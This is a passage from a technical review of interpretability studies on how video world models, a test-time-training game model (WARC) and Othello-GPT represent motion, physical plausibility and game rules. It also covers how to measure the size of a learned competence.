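Accuracy peaked in the middle third and then declined towards the output, so probing only the last layer would underestimate what the network represents. Joseph and colleagues also trained a new predictor on each layer of the smallest V-JEPA 2 and measured its surprise. The middle layers again gave the best results, but the predictor also did well on layer 0, where the linear probe was near chance. The predictor probably learned to extract the information itself, which is the problem Hewitt and Liang found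 with powerful probes.

### Speed early, direction late

To find out which aspects of motion become decodable at the jump, Joseph and colleagues made 392 short clips of a single ball rolling across a floor, seen from above. The clips covered eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting points. Linear probes could decode the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but could decode its direction reliably only from about a third of the way through the network.

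Information about speed appears in V-JEPA 2's early layers because each token covers two consecutive frames, so the input to the first layer already includes the amount of change between them. A fast ball changes more pixels than a slow one, whichever direction it moves.

Further tests found traces of direction even in the early layers, but they were scattered across patches and tied to particular places in the frame. Between layers 7 and 8 of the 24-layer network, direction suddenly became readable from single patches, and a probe trained on one half of the frame began to work on the other half. The direction signal that appears at layer 8 therefore has the same form wherever the ball is. A player needs something like this to apply what it learned from a ball at one end of the court to a ball at the other.

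The evidence is weaker for scenes with several moving objects. In clips of such scenes from the CLEVRER dataset, probes for each object's motion became more accurate at a similar depth. But they explained well under half of the variation, compared with 97% for direction in the single-ball clips.

### Does the plausibility judgement reuse direction?

Probes begin to detect direction and whether a clip is possible at the same depth, so the network might use direction to work out whether a clip is possible. Joseph and colleagues compared the probes' weights to see whether they rely on the same activations.

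A layer of the 24-layer network has 1,024 numbers per token, and a linear probe's weights pick out one direction in that 1,024-dimensional space. Several probes for the same variable together span a subspace, much as two arrows on a table span the tabletop. Principal angles measure how far apart two subspaces are. One finds the two closest directions, one from each subspace, and notes the angle between them. The next pair must be perpendicular to the directions already used, and so on until the smaller subspace runs out. An angle of 0° means that the subspaces share a direction, and 90° means that the pair has nothing in common. If the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the angles come from the singular values $\sigma_i$ of their product:

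$$\cos\theta_i = \sigma_i(Q_A^\top Q_B)$$

From the zone onwards, the average angle between the direction and plausibility subspaces was mostly about 69° to 75°, and between the speed and plausibility subspaces it was 80° to 83°. These angles are hard to interpret alone because a large subspace is fairly close to almost any other subspace, so the researchers also measured the share of the plausibility subspace that lies within the direction subspace. For a random $k$-dimensional subspace, the expected share is $k/1024$.

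The probes for direction and plausibility share no more than two unrelated subspaces of the same sizes would. At layer 8, where the direction subspace had 136 dimensions, the measured overlap was 12.9%, compared with 13.3% expected by chance. At layer 21, the average angle fell to 51.5° and the overlap rose to 38.8%. This increase is not evidence of late sharing, because the direction subspace there had 400 dimensions, which raised the overlap expected by chance to 39.1%.

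### What happens without local attention

Attention heads in the one-third zone differ from those elsewhere. Some attend mainly to patches that are close in space and time, while others in the same layers attend to distant ones. To test whether the local attention matters, Joseph and colleagues set tokens' attention to their neighbours in this zone to zero, rescaled the rest, and measured what information probes could still read. As a control, they tested classification of ImageNet photographs, which requires no information about motion.

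The 24-layer network represents a 16-frame clip as eight time steps, each with 14 by 14 patches.

| Attention removed | Direction (R², 1 = perfect) | Possible or impossible | Image classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Within 1 time step | 0.94 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Within 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |
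| Within 7 patches and 3 time steps | below 0 | 56.4% | 29.7% |

Removing attention within three patches and one time step almost eliminated the direction signal but lowered image classification accuracy by less than a percentage point. This shows that the removal had not simply broken the network, so the result is much better evidence than a drop in physics scores alone. Joseph and colleagues conclude that direction and plausibility depend on the same local processing, even though they occupy separate subspaces.

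In the table, removing attention within three time steps left the direction score at 0.83 but reduced the plausibility score almost to chance. The network evidently needs more than the ball's direction to recognise an impossible event, perhaps a comparison between moments that are further apart. These tables compare ranges of attention, not layers, so they don't show that the zone needs local attention more than other depths do.

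### Dozens of copies of one variable

To estimate how many dimensions carry a variable, Joseph and colleagues trained a probe, erased the part of the activations that it used, and trained another on what was left:

$$X^{(k+1)} = X^{(k)} - X^{(k)} Q_k Q_k^\top$$

Each row of X holds the activations for one clip, and $Q_k$ contains the directions used by the k-th probe. They repeated this until the probes performed close to chance. This took about 20 dimensions for plausibility at the one-third zone. For direction, it took about 40 to 50, rising to about 80 near the output.

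Those counts depend heavily on when the researchers stopped. Their subspace analysis used stricter stopping rules for direction and found 62 to 136 dimensions from layer 5 to layer 19, then exactly 400 in each of the last four layers, which looks like a limit on the number of probes. For plausibility, it found only 5 to 15 dimensions in most layers from 5 onwards. It is safest to conclude only that direction occupies dozens of dimensions.

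Part of the structure is a ring of many units in the network's MLPs. Each unit responds most strongly to one direction of motion and less strongly the further the ball's direction is from it, and the units' preferred directions cover the whole circle. Neuroscientists have found a similar arrangement in the visual cortex of monkeys. But changing only the ring, or only the direction used by any single probe, did not steer direction effectively.

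Redundancy would explain this. Suppose 20 groups of activations each encode the ball's direction, and the network uses their average. If an experimenter changes one group from "right" to "up", the other 19 still point right, and the average turns by only about 3°. Changing all 20 groups turns the average by the full 90°.

The steering results fit this explanation. The researchers tried to make every clip read as a ball moving at 90°. Before steering, a probe's readings were 82.9° from that target on average. Steering along one to five probes left an error of more than 50°, while using 20 reduced it to 11.9°. The probe that measured this error was trained on different clips from the steering probes, so its result is a better guide to how well steering works than the error below 0.5° that the paper's main text gives for steering along all the probes.

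Even so, the measured effect is a change in a probe's output, not in the network's behavior. The Othello experiment described earlier went further, because editing that network's internal representation of the board changed its moves.

*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) reports that two or three dimensions are enough to capture physical plausibility and that a single one can steer it. In the small model it tested, VideoMAE-base, probe accuracy rose only from 69.8% at layer 0 to a peak of 70.1% at layer 5. Alam added the probe's own weights to the activations and measured the result with the same probe, so the probe's output was bound to change. Adding the weights after layer 5 had no effect on the probe at layer 5 because information only moves forward through the network. The experiment is therefore very weak evidence that the network's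 own judgement can be steered.

### Is there a physics engine inside?

Game developers use physics engines, programs that store each object's position and velocity and update them with the same laws in every situation. Some psychologists think people understand physical scenes by running something similar in their heads. Others think people use separate rules of thumb for different tasks. Joseph and colleagues favor the second view for video networks. They argue that these networks spread information about direction over many dimensions and don't reuse it to judge plausibility, which they consider hard to reconcile with compact, shared variables.

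The evidence is good that no single place in these networks controls direction. It is much weaker on whether the networks reuse information about direction in other calculations, because a real physics engine could produce the same probe results. Suppose a program for the bat-and-ball game stores the ball's vertical speed in one memory cell and a flag in another, which it sets to 1 if the speed changes sign when the ball isn't touching anything. These illegal turns are as common for rising balls as for falling ones, so the flag is uncorrelated with the speed. Probes for the speed and the flag would each read only the cell storing that value, so the angle between them would be 90°, even though the program computes the flag from the speed.

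Nearly perpendicular probes rule out a narrower idea, that the plausibility signal is a weighted sum of direction signals. Intervening on direction would test reuse better. A researcher could reverse the direction signal halfway through an ordinary clip, using all the dimensions that steering requires, and check whether later layers then represent the clip as impossible. If they did, the network would be using direction to judge plausibility, whatever the angle between the probes.

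The acceleration result has a similar weakness. A physics engine might compute acceleration from changes in velocity, in which case acceleration should become readable later than velocity. Joseph and colleagues found that it is readable just as early, and they take this as evidence against an engine. But in the clips for this test, every ball started at rest and accelerated at a constant rate, so at any given moment a ball with twice the acceleration was moving twice as fast. A probe could therefore predict a ball's acceleration perfectly from its speed.

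Clips with a single ball also can't show whether a network represents each object separately. The ball's direction was readable from patches all over the frame. Spreading that information everywhere causes no confusion when only one object moves, but it would in a game with two balls.

### Other benchmarks, other depths

In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on video to predict vectors (V-JEPA), fill in missing pixels (VideoMAE) or generate video (LTX-Video). They found physical information weakest in the early layers and most readable at intermediate to late depth. That seems later than Joseph's one-third zone, but the studies measured different things.

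Punzo and colleagues probed only four depths, at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each network, so a jump at 33% would first appear in their data at 50%. They also used a harder benchmark, IntPhys2, which groups clips into sets of two possible and two impossible ones. A probe succeeds on a set only if it ranks both possible clips above both impossible ones, which would happen one time in six by chance. With a small nonlinear probe, V-JEPA 2 scored 16% at a quarter of its depth, no better than chance, and 54% at three quarters.

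The results disagree more clearly about the late layers. On a second benchmark, Minimal Video Pairs, V-JEPA 2's score rose from 52% at a quarter of its depth to 86% at the last layer, without the decline that Joseph and colleagues saw. Information is therefore not always lost towards the output. Differences in the clips, the scoring and the probes could each explain the disagreement.

On Minimal Video Pairs, V-JEPA 2's best score rose from 47.9% with a linear probe to 94.4% with a probe that could attend to separate patches and moments. The stronger probe scored only 8.8% when trained on randomised labels, so memorisation alone does not explain its success. Shuffling the frames lowered its score by about 30 points. But on IntPhys2, shuffling did not change the score of the same kind of probe on the newer V-JEPA 2.1, so some of that score must come from cues that don't depend on the order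 of events. The IntPhys2 test set has only 51 groups of clips, so small differences between models are unreliable.

Hristov and colleagues also used IntPhys2 and found that a linear probe on the largest V-JEPA 2 classified events in new scenes as possible or impossible with only 57.9% accuracy. The same activations revealed changes in appearance with 97.7% accuracy. The 85–95% in Joseph's study is therefore partly due to an easier benchmark.

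Physical quantities can also be readable in a network that hasn't learned physics. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) tested a network that learned to predict simulated fluids by V-JEPA's general method. Three measured quantities were more readable in this network than in an untrained one. But fluid quantities were at least as readable in two control networks that had never seen real fluid dynamics, one trained on still frames and the other on invented motion. Comparing a network only with an untrained one is therefore not enough to show that it learned physics.

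### Networks that generate video

Video generators have to produce the next frames, which is closer to what a game world model does. Many are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps. Researchers can normally record activations only for videos that these models generate. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran the process backwards from existing clips in three generators, WAN, CogVideoX and LTX, recorded the activations at each step, and then probed them.

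Probes could tell possible clips from impossible ones in all three generators. Probes on WAN averaged 81.3% across IntPhys and InfLevel, compared with 71.4% for one version of V-JEPA 2. Probes on the compressed video that enters the generators scored only 50%, so the information became readable inside them. It was most readable at block 22 of 30 in WAN and block 17 of 28 in LTX, both well past one third of the depth.

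The probes also recovered a thrown ball's starting position almost perfectly. R² for its starting velocity was 0.88 in WAN and at least 0.99 in the other two models. The clips came from the simulator of Kang and colleagues, whose own generators predicted motion badly outside their training range. So a generator may not continue the motion correctly even when a probe can read the velocity from it.

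When Esmati and colleagues added noise to one block at a time, the blocks where it affected plausibility most were not the ones where probes were most accurate. They were mainly blocks 3 to 5 in WAN and blocks near both ends in LTX. This is only weak evidence that early blocks compute the physics, because noise added early passes through every later block and may harm the video in many ways. But it is a good reason not to choose a layer to edit by probe accuracy alone.

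Esmati and colleagues found LTX more readable than the encoders on average, while Punzo and colleagues found it less readable with their strongest probe. The two groups used different benchmarks. They also obtained activations in different ways, which could matter a great deal. When Esmati and colleagues ran WAN backwards in 20 steps instead of 100, the clip still looked right but probe accuracy dropped from 82% to 57%.

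### From watching to playing

V-JEPA learned by watching, and Garrido and colleagues point out that it can't take actions into account and processes about three or four seconds of video at a time. They suggest that a network may need to handle objects to learn how they interact. Hristov and colleagues tested three world models that receive actions, in small simulated tasks. When they gave the models the reversed action but kept the real frames the same, prediction error rose, so the models were using the action. But changing colours also raised the error, and this test didn't trace the effect of actions through the layers. None of these layer-by-layer studies used a model that was playing a game.

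None of them tested whether a network could learn altered physics, either. The plausibility probes learned which events break the rules of the ordinary world, such as an object vanishing or jumping to a new place. In a game where a ball leaves through the top of the court and reappears at the bottom, both events follow the rules. A layer that separates possible clips from impossible ones would therefore be a good place to look for what a network expected before play, but not necessarily for what it learned from the game. After enough rallies, a model that has learned the rule should treat the ball's return at the bottom as normal and a bounce as surprising. V-JEPA can hardly pass that test with fixed weights, because its clips are too short to contain many rallies.

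The one-third figure may not transfer to vision-language models either. If the harness sends screenshots as separate images, the ball's direction can first appear only in the language model, as can any grouping learned from play. An experimenter should therefore probe all of the language model's layers, keep the patches separate instead of averaging them, and test whether a probe trained on one part of the court works on another. Steering would need to change many dimensions together, because otherwise a model that uses the ball's direction could appear to ignore it.

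## Is knowledge of a new game stored in the weights or built up during play?

Suppose a programmer writes a bat-and-ball game today and tosses a coin to decide whether the ball bounces off the top wall or passes through it and returns at the bottom. A model whose training ended last month can't have the result of that toss in its weights. Both versions open with the same screen, so the model must respond to it in the same way, apart from chance. If it later plays the two versions differently, the difference must come from something that happened during play.

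Information about the game could be in three places:

| Place | What it could hold | When it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fixed before play | How balls usually behave, and ways of working out a rule from examples | Not during play |
| Activations | The new rule, computed from the frames and moves in the input | When the harness drops those frames and moves |
| Notes or code outside the network | The new rule, in words or as a program | When the harness deletes them |

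A note affects the network only when the harness puts it back into the prompt, where it produces activations like any other text. But a computer can run code, such as the Python model of a game that Twin writes, without running the network.

Fixed weights can still supply much of the knowledge a model uses in a new game. Objects that leave one side of the screen and return on the other are common in old games, so a trained model may already represent both possible wall rules and need only one observation to choose between them.

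The weights can also hold a general method for finding rules. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a circuit called an induction head, which uses two attention layers to match the current state with earlier occurrences of it and read out what followed them. If the history contains "ball reaches top" followed by "ball appears at bottom", the circuit predicts that the ball will appear at the bottom the next time it reaches the top. In the other version of the game, the same weights would predict a bounce. A circuit that matched only identical frames would fail when the ball reached the top at a new spot, so how far this method generalises depends on how the circuit matches states.

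### A network that retrains as it plays

A model's weights can change during play. Onoda and colleagues built their world model, WARC, to update its weights after every move in an ARC-AGI-3 game. WARC is a vision transformer with 35 million parameters that uses the last three frames and actions to predict the colour of every cell in the next frame. The researchers first trained it on recordings of people playing 16 or 17 of the public games, then tested it on held-out games.

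WARC's input is the small coloured grid of ARC-AGI-3, which shows nearly everything that matters. WARC still has to learn which cells move together, but it doesn't have to identify objects in a photograph or account for shadows.

Each turn has three steps:

1. WARC predicts the next frame.
2. It receives the real next frame, and the researchers score the prediction.
3. It takes 20 small training steps on a mixture of the ten latest transitions and twenty older ones, including rotated copies.

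The basic update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_t), \qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(\text{real next frame})$$

where θ stands for all the weights and η sets the size of the step. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large when WARC gave the real frame a low probability. A cell adds 2.3 to the loss if WARC gave its true colour a probability of 0.1, but only about 0.1 if the probability was 0.9. The gradient ∇ points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so subtracting it makes the real frame more probable next time.

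WARC predicts each transition before training on it, so a good score can't come from having already trained on the answer. It takes in only three frames at a time, so anything it retains from earlier in the game must be in its weights.

### Counting exposures to a rule

The researchers' scoring tool, MechEval, tracks 69 mechanics in 20 games. They added logging to the game programs, which shows which mechanics fire on each turn and which cells each one changes. They then replayed 279 human recordings, each up to the end of the second level. If mechanic m changes the set of cells $C_m$, the accuracy of a prediction is

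$$\text{acc}_m = \frac{\text{cells in } C_m \text{ with the correct new colour}}{\text{all cells in } C_m}$$

Copying the previous frame gets 98.8% of the whole picture right but scores zero here, since every cell in $C_m$ changes.

An exposure is one occurrence of the mechanic. Exposures are counted from 0, so accuracy at exposure 0 is measured on the first occurrence, before the model has seen the mechanic happen. "Exposures to criterion" is the first exposure from which accuracy stays at 80% or more until the end. For example, if accuracy at exposures 0 to 5 is 0, 30, 85, 70, 90 and 90%, exposures to criterion is 4, because accuracy passes 80% at exposure 2 but drops below it at exposure 3.

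The table compares WARC with several alternatives. The lookup system has no network and predicts each cell from what happened earlier to cells with the same neighbours after the same kind of action.

| System | Updates weights during play | Accuracy before any exposure | Accuracy over all exposures | Mechanics that reached the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARC | Yes | 3.7% | 69.1% | 81% |
| WARC with frozen weights | No | 1.8% | 18.4% | 14% |
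| WARC without earlier training | Yes | 3.9% | 35.0% | 49% |
| WARC with a recurrent memory | No | 0.8% | 24.0% | 16% |
| DreamerV3 | Yes | 14.2% | 25.9% | 9% |
| Lookup | No weights | 0.1% | 32.9% | 23% |

The gap between 18.4% and 69.1% is strong evidence that WARC learned most of these mechanics during play. DreamerV3 had a head start, but some of its early successes may be lucky guesses, because it wrongly changed 3.07% of the cells that should have stayed the same, while only about 1.2% of cells change at all.

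WARC's median of 74 exposures to criterion may overstate how slowly it learns, because the measure is strict and one late mistake can undo a long run of good predictions. A mechanic typically fired only about 30 times in a recording, so the later part of its learning curve depends on a few long recordings. The median can also make a weak learner look better than it is, because a mechanic that never reaches the criterion counts as reaching it at its last exposure. The version with a recurrent memory had a median of 87, although it failed to learn 84% of the mechanics.

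Onoda and colleagues also checked whether WARC was learning individual mechanics or just getting used to each game. For 32 mechanics, they removed from the training examples every transition in which the mechanic fired, but kept the number of updates the same. Accuracy on those mechanics fell by 42.9 points, to about the level of the frozen network, so WARC had to train on transitions showing a mechanic to learn it.

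Earlier training still mattered, mainly because it sped up learning. In a separate experiment with a variant of WARC, the researchers changed the number of games used in the earlier training. After further training on a new game, the variant predicted 26.8% of frames perfectly if its earlier training had used two games and 35.3% if it had used twenty. Before that further training, no version predicted more than 3% perfectly, so the benefit of seeing more games was almost undetectable until the network trained on the new one. This experiment used only five test games and one training run per version, so the exact figures are uncertain.

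The frozen network had learned some conventions during training. For counters, such as a bar that shrinks with each move, it correctly predicted a median of 32% of the changed cells when a training game had a bar of the same form, and a median of 2% otherwise.

### Did WARC learn rules or remember frames?

In the main test of this question, researchers had WARC learn from one recording of a game, then froze it and tested it on other recordings of the same game. After 10 to 19 exposures, it was about 80% accurate on key presses that moved an object from a new place or in a new direction, and about 70% accurate on clicks on new objects or at new places. This is good evidence that its updated weights held something more general than a list of past frames.

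Predictions on the next level were about as good for key presses but only about 40% accurate for clicks. A second comparison, within single recordings, also found that clicks generalised less well:

| Situation, after 5 to 19 exposures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same move from the same place | 91.7% |
| Move from a new place | 86.9% |
| Move in a new direction | 77.3% |
| Same object, clicked at the same place | 72.6% |
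| Same object, clicked at a new place | 54.6% |
| New object | 35.6% |

WARC's success with new directions came partly from the researchers, who added rotated copies of each transition to its training examples, with the arrow keys relabelled to match. One move up therefore also gave it artificial examples of moves left, right and down. Accuracy was 14.5 points lower for new directions than for repeated moves with these copies, and 28.0 points lower without them. The rest of the evidence came from the game's own frames, which in at least one game were enough for WARC to predict the first move to the left after a single move up.

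WARC also tended to learn what a mechanic changes before learning when it applies. Once it had learned how an object moves, it predicted that the object would pass through a wall. The first time a move was blocked, it kept only 58% of the cells that should have stayed the same, compared with 89% for the frozen network. After at least five blocked moves, WARC did about as well as the frozen network. MechEval's main score doesn't reflect these errors because it covers only turns on which the mechanic fires.

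### Could activations have done the same job?

The version of WARC with a recurrent memory tests whether a network can learn without changing its weights. It carries activations from one transition to the next, so information from the whole recording can reach its prediction. During the network's earlier training, the researchers shuffled the key labels in half the recordings, so it had to use this memory to work out what each key did.

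It still averaged only 24.0% on new games. When it could also update its weights, it reached 70.0%, about the same as ordinary WARC. In this experiment, most of the learning came from the weight updates.

Activations may still be a good place to store new rules in other networks. Onoda and colleagues point out that learning from context emerges when networks train on many environments, and their networks had trained on at most 17. GPT-6 Astra, a much larger model, achieved near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 with its history or notes in the input. A small network may need to change its weights to learn rules that a large one can pick up from its input.

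The researchers also tested how much of WARC had to change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps each original weight matrix W and learns a correction made from two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

For a matrix W of 512 by 512 numbers and a rank of 64, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, a quarter as many as W. Over all exposures, WARC with LoRA was 1.4 points less accurate than the full version, a difference that could be chance. Over the first four exposures, it was 3.8 points more accurate. Updating only the last two blocks of the network lowered accuracy by 4.6 points. These results suggest that the corrections can be simple but work better when they are also made to earlier layers.

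### Better predictions, slightly better play

To test whether these predictions help a player, the researchers combined WARC with a program that explores a game systematically, keeping a map of the states it has reached and the actions it has tried. WARC predicts the result of each untried action, and the program usually picks the one whose predicted result looks least like anything seen so far in the level. Each version played the 25 public games ten times, for 1,000 actions per game.

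| Player | Runs that completed level 1 | Official score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 10.4% | 0.045 |
| Explorer alone | 31.6% | 0.149 |
| Explorer with frozen WARC | 34.4% | 0.181 |
| Explorer with WARC | 46.0% | 0.455 |
| Explorer with perfect predictions | 61.6% | 1.392 |

WARC tripled the explorer's score but still earned less than half a point out of 100. It scored 0.20 on a set of hidden games. Its improvement over frozen WARC in completing level 1 was uneven, with large gains in six games and losses in four, and could be due to chance.

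Even perfect predictions raised the score only to 1.392, because the explorer looked for new states without trying to infer the goal. When an available action would have finished the level, the explorer chose a different one 20% of the time. Poor play is therefore weak evidence that a system doesn't know a game's mechanics.

### Othello-GPT: rules in weights, the board in activations

Most networks' weights don't change while they play, so they have to track the current game in their activations. The best-known evidence that they can do this comes from Othello-GPT, an eight-layer network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022, *Emergent World Representations*). Players place discs on an 8-by-8 grid and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. The network received only lists of moves, such as "C5", and was never shown the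 board.

After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model made an illegal top prediction only 0.01% of the time in new games, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. The researchers then trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so it hadn't simply memorised sequences of moves.

Probes were used to check whether the network's activations contained the state of the board. The table shows the probes' error rate in classifying squares as black, white or empty.

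| Probe and network | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear probe, trained network | 11.3% | 3.4% | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| Nonlinear probe, untrained network | 25.5% | 25.8% | 26.2% | 26.4% |
| Linear probe, trained network | 21.9% | 20.6% | 22.2% | 23.1% |

The linear probe did badly because its labels were "black" and "white" rather than "mine" and "yours", which worked in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). A black disc switches between "mine" and "yours" on every turn, so no single direction in the activations always represents "black".

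In the steering experiment mentioned earlier, Li and colleagues changed one square of the board in these activations. Their method resembles WARC's update, but it changes the activations x and leaves the weights alone:

$$x' = x - \alpha\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here B′ is the board the researchers want, p is the probe, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's output is from B′. They repeated the edit at each layer from layer 4 to the last, because later layers could otherwise recover the old board from the earlier moves.

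After the edit, the network's list of legal moves had an average of 0.12 errors for the new board, compared with 2.68 without it. For boards that no legal game could produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. The second result is especially good evidence that the network derives its moves from the represented board, because it can't have encountered those boards in training.

Researchers still disagree about how complete this board is. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates its board and then computes the legal moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that the models learned very similar features of the board. But the Othello networks that Vafa and colleagues retrained tended to confuse boards with the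 same legal moves. Both findings could be right if a network represents most of the board but relies mainly on the parts that affect the next move. A network could also compute the board with many small rules, each for a few squares, and the edits would work just as well.

Whichever account is right, Othello-GPT learned the rules of Othello from millions of games before the test began, so only the position was new during a game. This is good evidence that activations can hold the state of a game, but it isn't evidence that they can hold a new rule.

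### Activations that reorganise with experience

A network with fixed weights can also represent a structure that someone has just invented. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed common words such as "apple" and "sand" at random on a grid. They moved at random from each word to a neighbouring one and gave the resulting list of words to the language model Llama-3.1-8B, which had to name a word that could come next. The task is like exploring an unfamiliar maze of named rooms without a map.

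The researchers averaged each word's activations over its recent appearances and plotted these averages along the directions in which they varied most. As the list grew, the plot came to resemble the grid, most clearly in later layers. In a version with the words in a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest. By layer 26 they were on opposite sides, matching their places in the ring.

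To measure the change, Park and colleagues used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average activation vector for word i, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. For example, if three words in a row have single-number activations of 0, 5 and 1, the squared differences between neighbours are 25 and 16, which add up to 41. If the activations are 0, 1 and 2, the total is only 2. The formula counts each pair twice, which doubles both totals. Giving every word the same vector would make the energy zero, but the plots showed that the words stayed distinct.

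The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's answers began to improve quickly. This timing suggests that the model formed the map first and then used it, but it doesn't prove that the map caused the improvement. Larger grids needed longer lists.

New meanings didn't always replace familiar ones. When the researchers put the days of the week in a new circular order, the model learned to answer correctly, but the strongest pattern at layer 21 was still the ordinary week. The new order appeared in weaker directions. A game that looks like Pong but has different rules could produce the same result, so a researcher who examined only the strongest patterns might miss the new rules.

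The model might work without a map, because an induction head could find the last appearance of "apple" and copy the word that followed. Park and colleagues compared the model's accuracy with two simple memorisation curves, which assume perfect answers after a word has appeared once or twice, and neither curve fitted. But this is weak evidence against copying in general, since a real copying circuit may improve gradually.

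In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) found signs of both processes. They mixed walks from two graphs, and the model's activations represented both graphs at once, in separate sets of directions. Copying late-layer activations from one run into another transferred the first run's preference for one graph almost completely. Late activations may carry little more than the choice of the next word, so this alone doesn't show that the model was using a map. Steering along the difference between the graphs also shifted the predictions as intended, while steering by the same amount along control directions did not.

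Park and colleagues tested the map more directly by moving a word's activations to another word's position along the three strongest directions. The model's top answer was then a neighbour of the new position 77% of the time in the ring and 68% in the grid, compared with 20% and 17% without the change. They describe this result as preliminary, but it shows that the map can affect the answer.

The map may be useful only for the task that produced it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same reorganisation in four other open models. The models could continue a walk, but did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to answer in a separate reply. Their activations during the walk were at least as well organised in the second case, so a poor map doesn't explain the difference.

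In another test, the models saw a walk and then examples of a rule such as "answer with the word two rows down". They got about 40% right on the 4 by 4 grid and generally did worse on larger ones. For the one-row version of the rule, picking a random neighbour would have scored about 30%. When Lepori and colleagues wrote each word's coordinates into the prompt, some models scored above 75%, so those models could work out the rule when the map was in text.

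## How large is the part of a network that holds the competence?

Suppose a vision-language model playing a game sees the ball pass through the top wall a few times and then starts moving its bat to the right place. If size means the number of changed weights, the new rule has size zero, because the weights haven't changed. If size means the number of directions in the activations, the answer may be dozens, since Joseph and colleagues needed dozens just to capture which way a ball was rolling. If size means the information needed to specify the rule, the answer is one bit, because the programmer chose between two wall rules by tossing a coin.

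These answers don't contradict one another, because they measure different things:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Dimensions of activity | Independent directions in a layer's activations that carry a variable |
| Weights | Numbers that training has to set, or that differ from an earlier version of the network |
| Components | Parts of the network that each do one job |
| Bits | Length of a description that is enough to reproduce the labels or the behaviour |

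### How few numbers does training need to adjust?

Training normally adjusts every weight in a network. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, tested how few numbers it could adjust and still succeed. They wrote the D weights of a network as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$$

Here θ₀ holds the random starting weights and P is a random matrix with D rows and d columns, and both stay fixed. Training adjusts only the d numbers in z, each of which shifts all D weights in fixed random proportions. The researchers increased d until the network reached 90% of the score of an ordinarily trained one, and called that value of d the intrinsic dimension of the task.

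A toy problem shows why this can work. Suppose a list of 1,000 numbers must satisfy ten conditions: the first hundred must add up to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on. Solutions can still vary in 990 independent ways, so the smallest z that can reach one almost certainly has ten numbers.

| Task | Weights in the network | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 562 | 4 |
| Recognising handwritten digits, convolutional network | 44,426 | 290 |
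| Making a simulated humanoid walk | 166,673 | 700 |
| Recognising handwritten digits, fully connected network | 199,210 | 750 |
| Classifying small photographs (CIFAR-10), convolutional network | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| Playing Pong from pixels | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |
| Classifying small photographs, fully connected network | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| Classifying larger photographs (ImageNet) | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 |

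Pong needed 6,000 adjustable numbers, only 0.6% as many as the network has weights. By this measure, Pong is much harder than walking. But the pole and humanoid tasks supply positions and speeds as numbers, while the Pong network received four frames of pixels and had to find the ball. Many of the 6,000 numbers may therefore have been needed to process the images. Repeating the Pong experiment with coordinates instead of pixels would show how many.

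Changing z moves all of the million or so weights, so the result doesn't mean that 6,000 particular weights hold the skill. The method estimates the skill's size but doesn't show where in the network it is.

### Grafting a skill onto an earlier network

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked for particular weights. They started with RoBERTa, a language network that had already learned from a large amount of text, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. They then built a hybrid of the two versions:

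$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \gamma \odot (\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}})$$

The mask γ contains a 1 or a 0 for each weight. The hybrid takes the fine-tuned value where the mask is 1 and keeps the earlier value where it is 0. An optimisation searches for a mask with few 1s that preserves the score.

Fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01% of those considered, were enough to recover at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy when the network had trained on 4,096 examples per task. Average accuracy fell from 92% to 91.3% on single-sentence tasks and from 84.3% to 80.9% on two-sentence tasks. With only 64 training examples, three tasks fell slightly short of 95%. Choosing the weights that had changed most during fine-tuning worked much worse than choosing them by optimisation.

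A count of weights leaves out the information needed to identify them. At 32 bits each, 8,500 weights take up 34 kilobytes, and recording which 8,500 they are out of about 85 million takes roughly another 16 kilobytes.

The result also depended on the fine-tuning method. Small grafts worked after fine-tuning with a simple optimiser, SGD, but not with the widely used AdamW, unless the researchers added a penalty for changing weights. A network can evidently learn the same task by changing a few weights or many, so a failed small graft is weak evidence that the task requires changing many.

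### Splitting weights into parts with separate jobs

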